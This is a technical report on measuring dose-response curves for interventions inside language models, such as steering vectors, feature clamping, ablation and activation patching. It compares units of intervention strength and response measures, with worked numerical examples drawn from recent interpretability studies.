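# Measuring dose and response when intervening on the internals of neural networks

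## Interventions on a network's internals and what a dose-response curve records

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, and reading them reveals little about why the model answers as it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network in terms of its parts. In one of its main methods, researchers change some of the network's internal activity while it runs and compare the output with what the network produces when left alone. Such a change is called an intervention. Its strength, in some stated unit, is the dose, and the resulting change in output or behaviour is the response. Both terms come from pharmacology, where a drug's effect can't be interpreted without knowing the amount taken.

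### From text to a prediction

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that passes upward through the layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block fetches information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks read the stream and add their result back to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods, write the update as

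x′ = x + attention(x), then x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′).

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so anything added at layer 10 is still available to layer 30 unless a layer in between adds its opposite. An intervention at a single layer can therefore change the final output.

An activation is the vector that a layer computes for one token of one input. Like any vector, it has a direction and a length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, but the second is twice as long. Each block normalises the stream before reading it. The common versions divide the vector by a measure of its size (one of them subtracts the average of its entries first) and then apply fixed learned weights. This keeps direction but discards length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) become the same vector. A block therefore responds to the proportions of the mixture in the stream, not the absolute amounts. *Towards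 Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that the output consequently converges to a distribution that depends only on the added vector's direction, and not on the prompt, as an experimenter adds more and more of that vector at every token position.

After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks the next token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

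### Concepts as directions

Adding a vector to an activation to change a network's behaviour rests on a working assumption called the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes a high-level concept, such as politeness or French, as a direction in the space of activations. The oldest evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, separate a weak version of the hypothesis (some concepts are linear) from a strong one (all are) and find much better support for the weak version. The counterexamples they cite include a network that tracks the state of a board game in a highly non-linear form.

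Researchers find directions in two main ways. The simpler is to run the model on texts that show a trait and on texts that lack it, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a steering vector.

The other way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers need this because a model appears to store more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times larger than the activation, according to Zhang and colleagues, and training penalises the autoencoder for using many entries at once. Each entry is a feature j, with a fixed direction f and, on any given input, an activation a that measures how strongly the feature is present.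 The sum of all the a·f terms only approximates the original activation, so if an experimenter replaces the original with this sum, the error can itself disturb the model.

### The interventions and where their strength is set

In the table below, h is the residual stream at one layer, o is any internal quantity (a neuron, the output of an attention head, a whole block), x is the input under study and x* is a different input.

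| Intervention | Formula | Strength setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector | h becomes h + αv | Explicit: α |
| Scaling | o becomes αo | Explicit: α, where 1 means no change |
| Clamping | a becomes c | Explicit: c, though the size of the change is c − a |
| Projecting a direction out | h becomes h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v | Hidden |
| Zero ablation | o becomes 0 | Hidden |
| Mean ablation | o becomes its average over a dataset | Hidden |
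| Resample ablation | o becomes o(x*), with x* drawn from a set of other inputs | Hidden |
| Activation patching | o becomes o(x*), with x* chosen to differ from x in a known way | Hidden |

Adding a steering vector is the intervention with the simplest dose setting. The setting is a number α, usually called the coefficient, which multiplies a vector v that is the same for every input. A negative α pushes away from the trait. The dose depends on v as well as α, since doubling v and halving α leaves the experiment unchanged. Units that account for this come later in the report.

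Scaling multiplies a feature's activation by α, so a feature that is inactive on some input stays inactive at any α. Clamping sets the activation to a value c whatever the input, which amounts to adding (c − a)f to the stream, where a is the feature's original activation and f is its direction. Clamping a feature to 10 therefore adds 8 units if its activation is 2, but only 1 unit if its activation is 9. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping its features.

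Projecting out a direction v removes the part of the activation that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard formula has no adjustable strength, but adding one is easy. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models that can be misled by written words in a picture, measures how much of v the activation contains, multiplies that amount by a strength α, and subtracts the product. It leaves activations that point away from v unchanged. Setting α = 1 removes the component completely, while α = 2 reverses its sign instead of removing it.

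Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value meant to remove its information. Activation patching is a more targeted method. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching preserves what the two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the sentence is about a place, whereas zeroing the component would destroy that information too.

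The result of patching also depends on the direction of the swap. Patching activations from an altered prompt into the original run shows which components the behaviour needs, and Heimersheim and Nanda treat resample ablation as another name for this. Patching from the original run into the altered one shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour. If the behaviour needs components A and B together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough by itself, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one at a time has no effect, so neither appears to matter.

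The strength of each of these replacements is the distance between the old value and the new one, though it isn't given as an explicit number. For example, if a neuron's value is 4 and its average is 3, zero ablation changes it by 4 and mean ablation changes it by 1. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference inputs among the choices that affect such results and that authors often leave implicit.

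### The dose-response curve

Pharmacologists handle the same difficulty by measuring the effect at many doses and plotting it, with dose on the horizontal axis and response on the vertical. Farinde, in *Dose-Response Relationships*, names three properties of such a curve: its location along the dose axis, its slope, and the greatest response it reaches. A common formula for it is the Hill equation,

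R(d) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) · dⁿ / (dⁿ + EC50ⁿ),

where d is the dose, R₀ is the baseline (the response at dose zero) and R_max is the upper limit. EC50 is the dose at which the response is halfway between those two. The exponent n, the Hill coefficient, sets the steepness. StatPearls (2025), a medical reference, describes a value above 2 as steep and one above 3 as close to all-or-nothing.

In an invented example, an experimenter intervenes on a model's feature for the sea. Without the intervention, 2% of replies mention the sea. The upper limit is 82%, the EC50 is a coefficient of 6, and n is 3. The response is still 2% at a coefficient of 1 and rises to 5% at 2, an increase that a small test could easily miss. At 3 it reaches 11%. The threshold, the lowest dose with a response clearly above the baseline, is somewhere around 3, but its exact place depends on how many replies the experimenter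 samples. The response is 42% at a coefficient of 6 and 73% at 12. The curve then flattens, and doubling the coefficient again to 24 adds only eight points, bringing the response to 81%. The EC50 is 6 because 42% is halfway between 2% and 82%. The dose at which half of the replies mention the sea is slightly higher.

Potency and efficacy summarise the curve, and people often confuse them. Ezzine, Gale and colleagues (2026) complain of this confusion in their own profession in *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice*. Potency is how little dose is needed for an effect, so a low EC50 means high potency. Efficacy is how large the effect can become. Potency is also comparative. The IUPAC Gold Book's *potency* entry defines it against a standard reference, and a steering coefficient of 6 likewise counts as low or high only relative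 to another coefficient in the same unit.

The analogy with drugs has limits. Unlike a drug dose, α can be negative. The S-shape also has a different origin. In pharmacology, the curve is usually a hyperbola on a linear dose axis and becomes an S when the axis is logarithmic, according to the Pharmacology Education Project's page *dose response relationships* (2025). Steering can give an S on a linear axis. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, adding αv changes every logit linearly with α, and softmax turns those changes into a sigmoid for the probability of the target concept. They found a mostly sigmoidal trend in real models as well. Some experiments don't cover enough of the dose axis to show a bend. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along five moral themes, and straight lines fitted well enough (R² of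 at least 0.90 for all five) that one slope per theme could summarise the curve.

### How a single strength ranks features wrongly

Two hypothetical features, A and B, promote the same behaviour from a baseline of zero, both with n = 3. Feature A has an EC50 of 3 and an upper limit of 40%, while feature B has an EC50 of 12 and an upper limit of 90%.

| Coefficient | Response to A | Response to B |
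|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | under 1% |
| 5 | 33% | 6% |
| 11 | 39% | 39% |
| 20 | 40% | 74% |
| 40 | 40% | 88% |

A laboratory that tests features A and B at a coefficient of 5 will report that A has more than five times the effect of B. A laboratory that tests them at 20 will report that B has almost twice the effect of A, and one that tests them at 11 will report equal effects. All three results are correct. A is more potent and B is more efficacious, so which one is stronger depends on the dose.

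*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the effects of the same steering vectors in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model works through a task with tools over several turns. The usual summary is the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. In all five combinations of model and steering task that Pinto could score, this ratio was above 1 at some dose and below 1 at another. For one of the two tasks on Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from about 10 to 0.84 as the dose rose. The fitted curves level off at nearly the same height, but the agent curve reaches its midpoint at a coefficient of about 21 and the chat curve at 33, so at a low dose the agent effect is already rising while the chat effect has hardly changed. Testing only a low dose would therefore suggest that the model is far more steerable as an agent than in chat.

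An activation that is large whenever a behaviour occurs may accompany it without causing it, and later layers may cancel it out. Zhang and colleagues therefore call intervention the gold standard for locating the parts responsible for a behaviour, and they take a large change in output as the sign of a critical part. But whether an intervention produces a large change or none can depend on the dose, so some recent work reports results at several doses. *Genesis Steering* (2026) gives the rate of the intended behaviour at each dose over 100 prompts, with its standard error and the share of replies that had degenerated. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested sparse-autoencoder features at nine coefficients from 0 to 20. In a model with nine billion parameters, 2.7% of the features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 needed more than the top coefficient to reach the study's threshold. A study with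 a lower maximum would have dismissed at least as many features as ineffective.

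## Units of dose: comparing strength across features, layers and models

A coefficient of 20 can be a large dose in one model and a negligible one in another, so comparing doses across experiments requires a common unit. Researchers have tried several units, each of which holds a different property of the intervention constant. The right choice depends on what is being compared.

### The raw coefficient

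The simplest unit is the raw coefficient α. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) used α = 5 for every feature it steered. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the usual way of choosing α as ad hoc tuning. α is adequate for comparing doses of one vector at one layer of one model, but it is misleading in wider comparisons because vectors differ in length.

*Genesis Steering* uses refusal vectors for the model Tülu-3-8B that range in length from 2.8 to 5.9. After each vector was rescaled to length 1, the dose that switched the median prompt between refusing and complying differed little from vector to vector. With the original vectors, the same doses would correspond to coefficients from 0.82 to 2.46 on one set of harmful requests, so some vectors would look three times as efficient as others, mainly because they are longer.

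Once v has length 1, α is the length of the added vector. When adding several directions at once, the length of the sum also depends on the angles between them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the unit directions of one set of features had a sum of length 1.91, so a coefficient of 500 on the set changed the activation about as much as a coefficient of 1,000 on a single feature.

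Absolute length still doesn't transfer between models. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) added unit-length directions for categories of disease to 11 models at strengths of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The best strength was 3 in one Qwen model and 100, the highest tested, in all six Gemma models. The probability of the correct answer also rose least in the Gemma models, by less than 0.02, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 in the others. We can't tell from the raw numbers whether the Gemma models are harder to steer or whether 100 is a small dose for them.

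### Relative strength

Dividing by the typical size of the activation addresses this problem. The relative strength is

η = |α|·‖v‖ / r,

where r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses this definition for seven behaviours in four models. Raj first rescales all the vectors at a layer to their average length, so that α has one meaning within the layer. The division by r is still necessary because the residual stream changes in scale with depth and from one architecture to another.

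Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, provides a worked example. Shi steered models along a unit-length direction that separates moral questions about rules from moral questions about consequences. At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, the average activation had a length of about 430, and the coefficient was 60. Shi compares this with a coefficient of 7 in a model whose activations have a length of about 50:

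60 / 430 ≈ 0.14 and 7 / 50 = 0.14.

The two coefficients differ by a factor of more than eight, but the relative strength is the same. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, both doses rotate the activation by arctan(0.14), or about 8 degrees. In Llama-3.1-8B, a coefficient of 2 gave the same relative strength.

Shi attributes the length of 430 to quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits (here four). That explanation is doubtful, because Shi loaded Llama in four-bit form too, and a coefficient of 2 at a ratio of 0.14 implies that its activations have a length of only about 14. A difference between the model families seems at least as likely, and Shi did not repeat the experiment at full precision. The conversion works whatever the cause. Shi also takes the similar effects in Qwen and Llama as evidence that the ratio is what matters. This evidence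 is fairly weak, because the effects match only qualitatively and would probably still do so if the ratio were off by a sizeable amount.

The value of r depends heavily on which tokens go into the average. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the standard deviation of activation length as a percentage of its mean. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was 7% for the last token of each prompt and 11% for generated tokens, but 479% when they pooled all prompt tokens. Most of that spread comes from the first token, whose activation can be far longer than the rest in Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the standard deviation was 53% of the mean even for last tokens alone.

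The average activation length depends on which tokens are averaged. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, it was 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the generated text. A coefficient of 1,000 therefore has an η (coefficient divided by average length) of 0.63 using the prompt average and 1.19 using the generated-text average. Based on the prompt average, steering should have lengthened activations by a factor of 1.18, but the measured factor was 1.57, close to what the generated-text average implies. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, uses the median length at each layer, which a few extreme tokens barely affect.

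Another solution is to compute the ratio separately for each token. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scale the added vector by the length of each token's activation, so h becomes h + α‖h‖v, where v has length 1. Their α is a relative strength, so it isn't comparable with Shi's α. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, instead measures the ratio after the intervention, as ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, where h′ is the changed activation. This works for any intervention, including ablation and patching. Srivastav used it to compare two methods of finding a language direction at equal ρ.

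### Angle and length

Each block normalises the residual stream before processing it, so the angle of rotation describes the next block's input better than η does. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), which steers with single neurons, finds that the vector a neuron adds is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding it rotates the activation by about arctan(η) and increases its length by a factor of about √(1 + η²).

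| Relative strength η | Rotation | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 8° | 1% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 12% |
| 1 | 45° | 41% |
| 2 | 63° | 124% |
| 5 | 79° | 410% |

At small doses, adding a vector rotates the activation with almost no change in its length. At large doses, the angle levels off near 90 degrees, while the length keeps growing in proportion to the dose. Raising η from 2 to 5, for example, adds only 15 degrees.

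The calculation changes when the activation already points partly towards v or away from it. If c is the cosine of the angle between them before steering, then for a positive dose

new cosine = (c + η) / √(1 + 2cη + η²),

and the square root in the denominator is also the factor by which the length changes. With η = 0.5, an activation at right angles to v rotates by 27 degrees. One that starts 60 degrees from v rotates by only 19 degrees and becomes 32% longer. One that starts 120 degrees from v rotates by 30 degrees and becomes 13% shorter. A fixed coefficient thus gives different tokens different changes of angle and different changes of length, even if their activations are equally long.

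Some methods set the angle directly. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation within a plane and keeps its length fixed. With length held constant, adding a vector and projecting out a direction are both special cases of rotation. Addition cannot turn the activation by 180 degrees, and projection always leaves it at 90 degrees to the direction. Steering and one form of ablation can therefore be compared on a single scale, the angle.

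Aparin and Gaintseva tested what angle and length each contribute, using seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They first trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from activations. The classifiers did almost as well when every activation had the same length, and close to chance when length was the only information. They then steered each token to a chosen cosine γ with the concept direction, which takes a coefficient of

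α = ‖h‖ · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c).

For an activation at right angles to v, a γ of 0.7 requires an η of 0.98. Addition at this dose makes the activation 40% longer, while rotation to the same angle keeps its original length. Although the final directions are identical, rotation harmed the model's general abilities far more than addition did and caused a much larger rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lengthening the rotated activation by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the intended behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

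Length matters even though every block discards it. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has room for more information besides the concept. A more concrete explanation is that the residual stream keeps a running total. Rotation to a γ of 0.7 shrinks everything at right angles to v to 71% of its former size, while addition leaves it intact. Later layers then add outputs of roughly their usual size, which outweigh the shrunken content more easily. However, when Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed vector to all tokens, rescaling the result to its original length changed little, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly. They conclude that steering needs two settings, one for angle and one for length. This is sound as geometry, but the importance of length evidently varies with the method.

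### The natural range of a feature

Sparse-autoencoder features differ in the range of values they take on ordinary text. A dose of α = 5 is outside the natural range of a feature that never exceeds 2, but modest for one that reaches 50. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) therefore measures dose in two units based on the feature's own activations. The activation a becomes either a + kσ, where σ is the feature's standard deviation and k is 2, 5 or 10, or a + k·a_max, where a_max is its largest activation in a dataset and k is 1, 2 or 5. The length of the added vector is the change in a multiplied by the length of the feature's direction. Adding a_max to a feature already at its maximum doubles its activation, whereas clamping the feature to a_max would leave it unchanged.

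Standard deviations are easy to misread here because most features are zero on nearly every token. Take a feature that equals 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is about 1, so a dose of ten standard deviations, which sounds extreme, only raises the feature from zero to its usual active value. A feature's maximum has a different weakness, since it usually increases with the size of the dataset.

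Shi applied a similar check to the whole activation. At α = 60, 94.2% of its entries stayed within three standard deviations of their unsteered averages, and Shi concluded that the intervention was within the normal distribution. But if the entries followed a bell curve, 99.7% would fall in that range without steering, so steering would have raised the share outside it from 0.3% to nearly 6%.

The size of a dose by these standards may not predict its effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, steering changed the probability of the answer by a median of only 0.02% to 0.09%. A related unit is the average difference between two classes of input. Srivastav uses it for pairs of languages, and it is more useful for judging ablations.

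### The shift that a prompt produces

An instruction in the prompt also changes activations, and the size of that change can serve as a unit of dose. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) have the model write a response under a prompt that asks for some trait, such as flattery, then run it again on the same response with that request removed from the prompt. They subtract the second set of activations from the first, token by token. A dose of 1 is as much change as the instruction causes at that layer.

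This unit is attractive because the model produces such changes in normal use, but they have no single size to report. In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction shifted some tokens strongly and left others almost untouched, so a constant vector that matches the average shift is too strong for some tokens and too weak for others. Heyman and Vandeputte train a small function that estimates the right coefficient for each token from its activation, then apply one global α to all tokens. The unit also depends on the wording of the instruction, since a more insistent prompt would presumably cause a larger shift.

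### Matching doses by their effect on the output

All the units so far measure the change to the activation. The alternative is to define doses as equal when they change the model's output equally. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is the normal next-token distribution and q is the steered one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

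Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure it on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. For each direction, they search for the coefficient that brings the average divergence over 16 tokens to between 0.09 and 0.11. Only then do they compare the directions' effects on the behaviour. Their reason for not matching length is a formula for small doses of a vector v with coefficient c:

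KL ≈ ½ c² · vᵀFv.

The Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly the output responds to a small step in each direction. If vᵀFv is 0.2 for one unit-length direction and 0.002 for another, the first reaches a divergence of 0.1 at a coefficient of 1, and the second reaches it at a coefficient of 10. With a coefficient of 1 for both, the steps have equal length, but the first produces a hundred times the divergence of the second.

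The formula fails at larger doses. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) measured KL at steering multipliers of 5, 10 and 20 for ten pairs of US states, trying to switch the model from one state to the other. For eight of the pairs, the divergence rose almost linearly with the dose, not with its square, though three points per pair is thin evidence. The slopes differed between pairs, so the same multiplier produced different divergences.

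KL can also be used to limit steering strength. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers agents with stored vectors, tries a fixed list of strengths and picks the largest one that keeps the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions within a set limit.

Luo and colleagues point out that the match holds only for the prompts, number of tokens and model settings that produced it. Because the unit fixes in advance how far the output moves, experimenters also can't use it to measure how far a given change in the activation moves the output.

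### Position, duration and schedule

Two experiments with an η of 0.14 are very different if one changes a single token and the other changes five hundred. A dose therefore has an extent as well as a strength. The extent includes which layers and token positions the experimenter changes, the number of tokens, and any schedule by which the strength varies.

Papers differ widely in which tokens and layers they steer. Srivastav distinguishes between steering the last prompt token, steering only the generated tokens, and steering both, which is the default. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* steers every position, including the formatting tokens of the chat template. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* steers several layers and multiplies the dose by 1 − layer/31, so its nominal α of 0.30 becomes 0.20 at layer 10 and 0.10 at layer 21. These additions accumulate from layer to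 layer.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked how far strength can substitute for duration. Their method, prefix steering, starts at the last prompt token and stops after a few tokens, sometimes after one. For a single attention head, they show that adding λv at a set of positions has approximately the same effect on the head's output as adding βv at just one of them, where

β = λ × (attention to the whole set) / (attention to the one position).

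If the head attends equally to five steered tokens, a single-token dose must be five times as strong to match steering all five. If the chosen token receives half of the attention, doubling the dose is enough. The derivation assumes that steering leaves the attention weights roughly unchanged. When one steered token was compared with 128 in OLMo 3 7B, β gave a closer match than any other strength tested.

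Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that a match at one attention head does not determine the best dose for behaviour, because repeated steering also alters all later computation. In tests on four models and five tasks, steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. They also tried schedules in which the strength decays or adapts as the text gets longer. Several had a stronger effect on behaviour, but they did not consistently avoid a greater loss of ability.

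In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to make three reasoning models respond safely to harmful requests by changing just one token. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer. To match the edit across models, the researchers divided the length of the added vector by the average length of the activation at the third token of the chain of thought. They capped this ratio at 0.55, in line with its value in their 8-billion-parameter model. Below the cap, they chose the coefficient that most favoured safe continuations over unsafe ones.

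| Model size | Coefficient α |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 8 |
| 7 billion | 12 |
| 8 billion | 1 |

The coefficients differ twelvefold for edits of broadly similar relative size. The sizes match only roughly because a cap sets an upper limit for each model, not an exact value.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, this one edit raised the share of fully safe responses from 29% to 82%. The gain depended heavily on timing, even with the same vector at the same length. It was 27 to 55 percentage points for an edit at any of the second to sixth tokens, but 8 to 12 points at the seventh to ninth.

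The same study found that a dose lasting one token affected the rest of the response through the text it altered. In 94% of the comparable cases, the edit changed the next word from "I" to "the". Making that substitution by hand, without changing any activation, reproduced about 98% of the gain. Making the edit but forcing the original next word produced almost none.

This helps explain an apparent conflict. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) concludes that an experimenter must repeat an intervention during generation to keep a continuous effect. That work tracks internal activations, partly with the text held fixed. When the text is fixed, an edit cannot act by changing what the model writes, which was the route that mattered in REACT. A single edit's effect on activations can fade quickly while its effect on the text already written remains.

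### Where normalisation stops helping

Vectors of equal length can have very different effects. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues learned a vector for each of the first five tokens of the chain of thought, scaled each to length 1, and measured its effect on the next-token distribution. The KL divergence was 0.000002 at the first token and 0.093 at the third, tens of thousands of times larger. Because each position had its own vector, the gap reflects differences in direction as well as position.

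Features at the same layer also differ. *Look Before You Steer* finds that a feature with many close neighbours in the autoencoder's dictionary reaches the same behavioural threshold at a much smaller coefficient than an isolated one. Steering along one direction also partly steers along every nearby direction. Normalising still removes much of the variation, and in one test covered later it reduced a 479-fold spread of midpoints to about 22-fold.

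The dose an experimenter sets may also differ from the dose that reaches the rest of the network. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise the output of the feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream. Setting a neuron inside that block to a very large value makes the block's output point along the neuron's direction, but the normalisation then resets the output's length. *Leverage Is Not Reach* identifies this as a cap on how far a single neuron can move the stream in these models, so raising the value beyond a certain point moves the stream almost no further.

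Steering the residual stream directly avoids that cap, though later layers still process the steered activations. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* steered at layer 16 and compared feature activations with a reference dataset at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31. The match varied smoothly with α at every layer, and the best α stayed in a similar range. This was only one setup, and other models or larger doses may behave differently.

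The delivered dose is easy to measure at the point of intervention. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* records the length of each token's activation before and after the change, and the cosine between the two versions. These measurements revealed an actual lengthening of 1.57, compared with the predicted 1.18.

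## Choosing the response measure and the controls

The response measure needs as much care as the dose measure, because the same intervention can look gradual, abrupt or inert depending on how the experimenter scores the output. A response is evidence about a particular direction or component only if comparable interventions elsewhere in the network have less effect.

### One effect on four scales

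For a question with one right and one wrong answer, the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a natural unit for transformers because anything a component adds to the residual stream also adds some amount to the logit difference, though normalisation makes this only approximately true. Log-probability is the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, measured in nats. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model ranks the right answer first.

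In the invented example below, each unit of dose adds 2 to the logit difference. The probabilities of the two answers sum to 1, so the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−logit difference)).

| Dose | Logit difference | Probability | Log-probability | Right answer on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | −5.01 | no |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | −3.05 | no |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9% | −1.31 | no |
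| 3 | 1 | 73.1% | −0.31 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 95.3% | −0.05 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | −0.01 | yes |
| 6 | 7 | 99.9% | −0.001 | yes |

Each step in dose changes the logit difference by the same amount, but it raises the probability of the right answer by 4 percentage points at first, 46 in the middle and less than 1 at the end. The probability curve therefore seems to have a threshold near dose 2 and to saturate near dose 4. When the same data are plotted as accuracy, they look like a switch between doses 2 and 3. Log-probability rises almost steadily at low doses, then flattens as the right answer approaches certainty. A bend in any of these curves needs an explanation in terms of the network only if it also appears in the logit difference.

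The EC50 on a probability scale has the same problem, because it depends on both the strength of the intervention and the strength of the model's original preference. Here the probability reaches 50% at a dose of 2.5. A prompt that starts at a logit difference of −9 would need a dose of 4.5, even though each unit of dose changes the logit difference by the same amount.

A serious weakness of the logit difference is that it can rise because the model is breaking. Suppose the wrong answer starts with a log-probability of −0.5 and the right one with −8, a difference of −7.5. If a huge dose makes all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary equally likely, both answers have a log-probability of about −10.8. The difference has risen to zero, which looks like a large recovery, even though the right answer has become less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer separately.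 They also suggest computing several measures, since this takes little extra work and the choice of measure can change which components a study identifies.

### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

Multiple-choice questions make logits easy to use, but a steering vector may push towards a letter instead of a meaning, and a test that never changes the lettering can't detect this. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. Averaged over four models, steering moved the score 4.63 towards the target with the original lettering. With the five other letterings, the average movement was still 3.00 to 4.13 towards the target's old letter, but −0.97 to 2.18 towards its meaning. In a fuller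 test, steering followed meaning more than letters in one of the four, a Qwen model, and on another dataset the vectors followed meaning overall.

Written answers can also lead to a different verdict than two-option scores. Gao and colleagues tested three published vectors on Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vector greatly raised the two-option score but did not clearly change written replies. The sycophancy (flattery) vector lowered the two-option score by 0.48 but raised the score for judged text by 1.11. The scales and doses differ, so only the signs are comparable. Raj found that steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the judged rate of hallucination, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4, as would be expected if steering in either direction mostly made the answers worse.

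Scoring written text usually requires a judge, a second language model that rates each reply according to instructions. The judge's reliability depends on which attribute it rates. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of text-generating diffusion models, compared a judge with people on 100 steered texts and found 99% agreement on sentiment but 73% on fluency. For a similar three-level rating scheme, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.58 between the judge and human raters, about the same as the 0.57 correlation among the humans themselves.

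Judges also disagree with each other. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), judges from different model families chose between "steered", "baseline" and "tie" in 7,200 comparisons and agreed on 59.2% of them. Rewording the judge's instructions changed individual verdicts about as much as switching judges did. However, Gao and colleagues found that the median of three judges' scores had a correlation of 0.927 with human scores on 180 replies. A judge can work well, but experimenters need to check it on the behaviour and at the doses they are studying. If its errors grow as the text degenerates, they will distort the dose-response curve. Agreement was weakest on fluency, which matters for finding the point of collapse.

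### Huang's ablation study

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes a small experiment in which the placement of the intervention, the response measure and the controls each changed the conclusion. The model, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block). Given four words and then the first three again, the model should copy the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell.

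Experimenters intervene through a hook, a piece of code that intercepts an activation while the model runs. An attention block joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by an output projection matrix, which mixes them. A hook that removes one head must therefore act before the projection. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of numbers after the projection, which removes a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

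The choice of measure mattered because GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying questions right and 0.0% of the comparison addition problems. At 0%, accuracy can't fall, which is a floor effect. Near 100%, it falls only if the damage changes the top word, so it misses smaller losses of confidence. Log-probability averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on addition, and could rise or fall on both tasks. The copying average corresponds to a probability of about 44%, so the right word wasn't close to certain even though it was nearly always on top.

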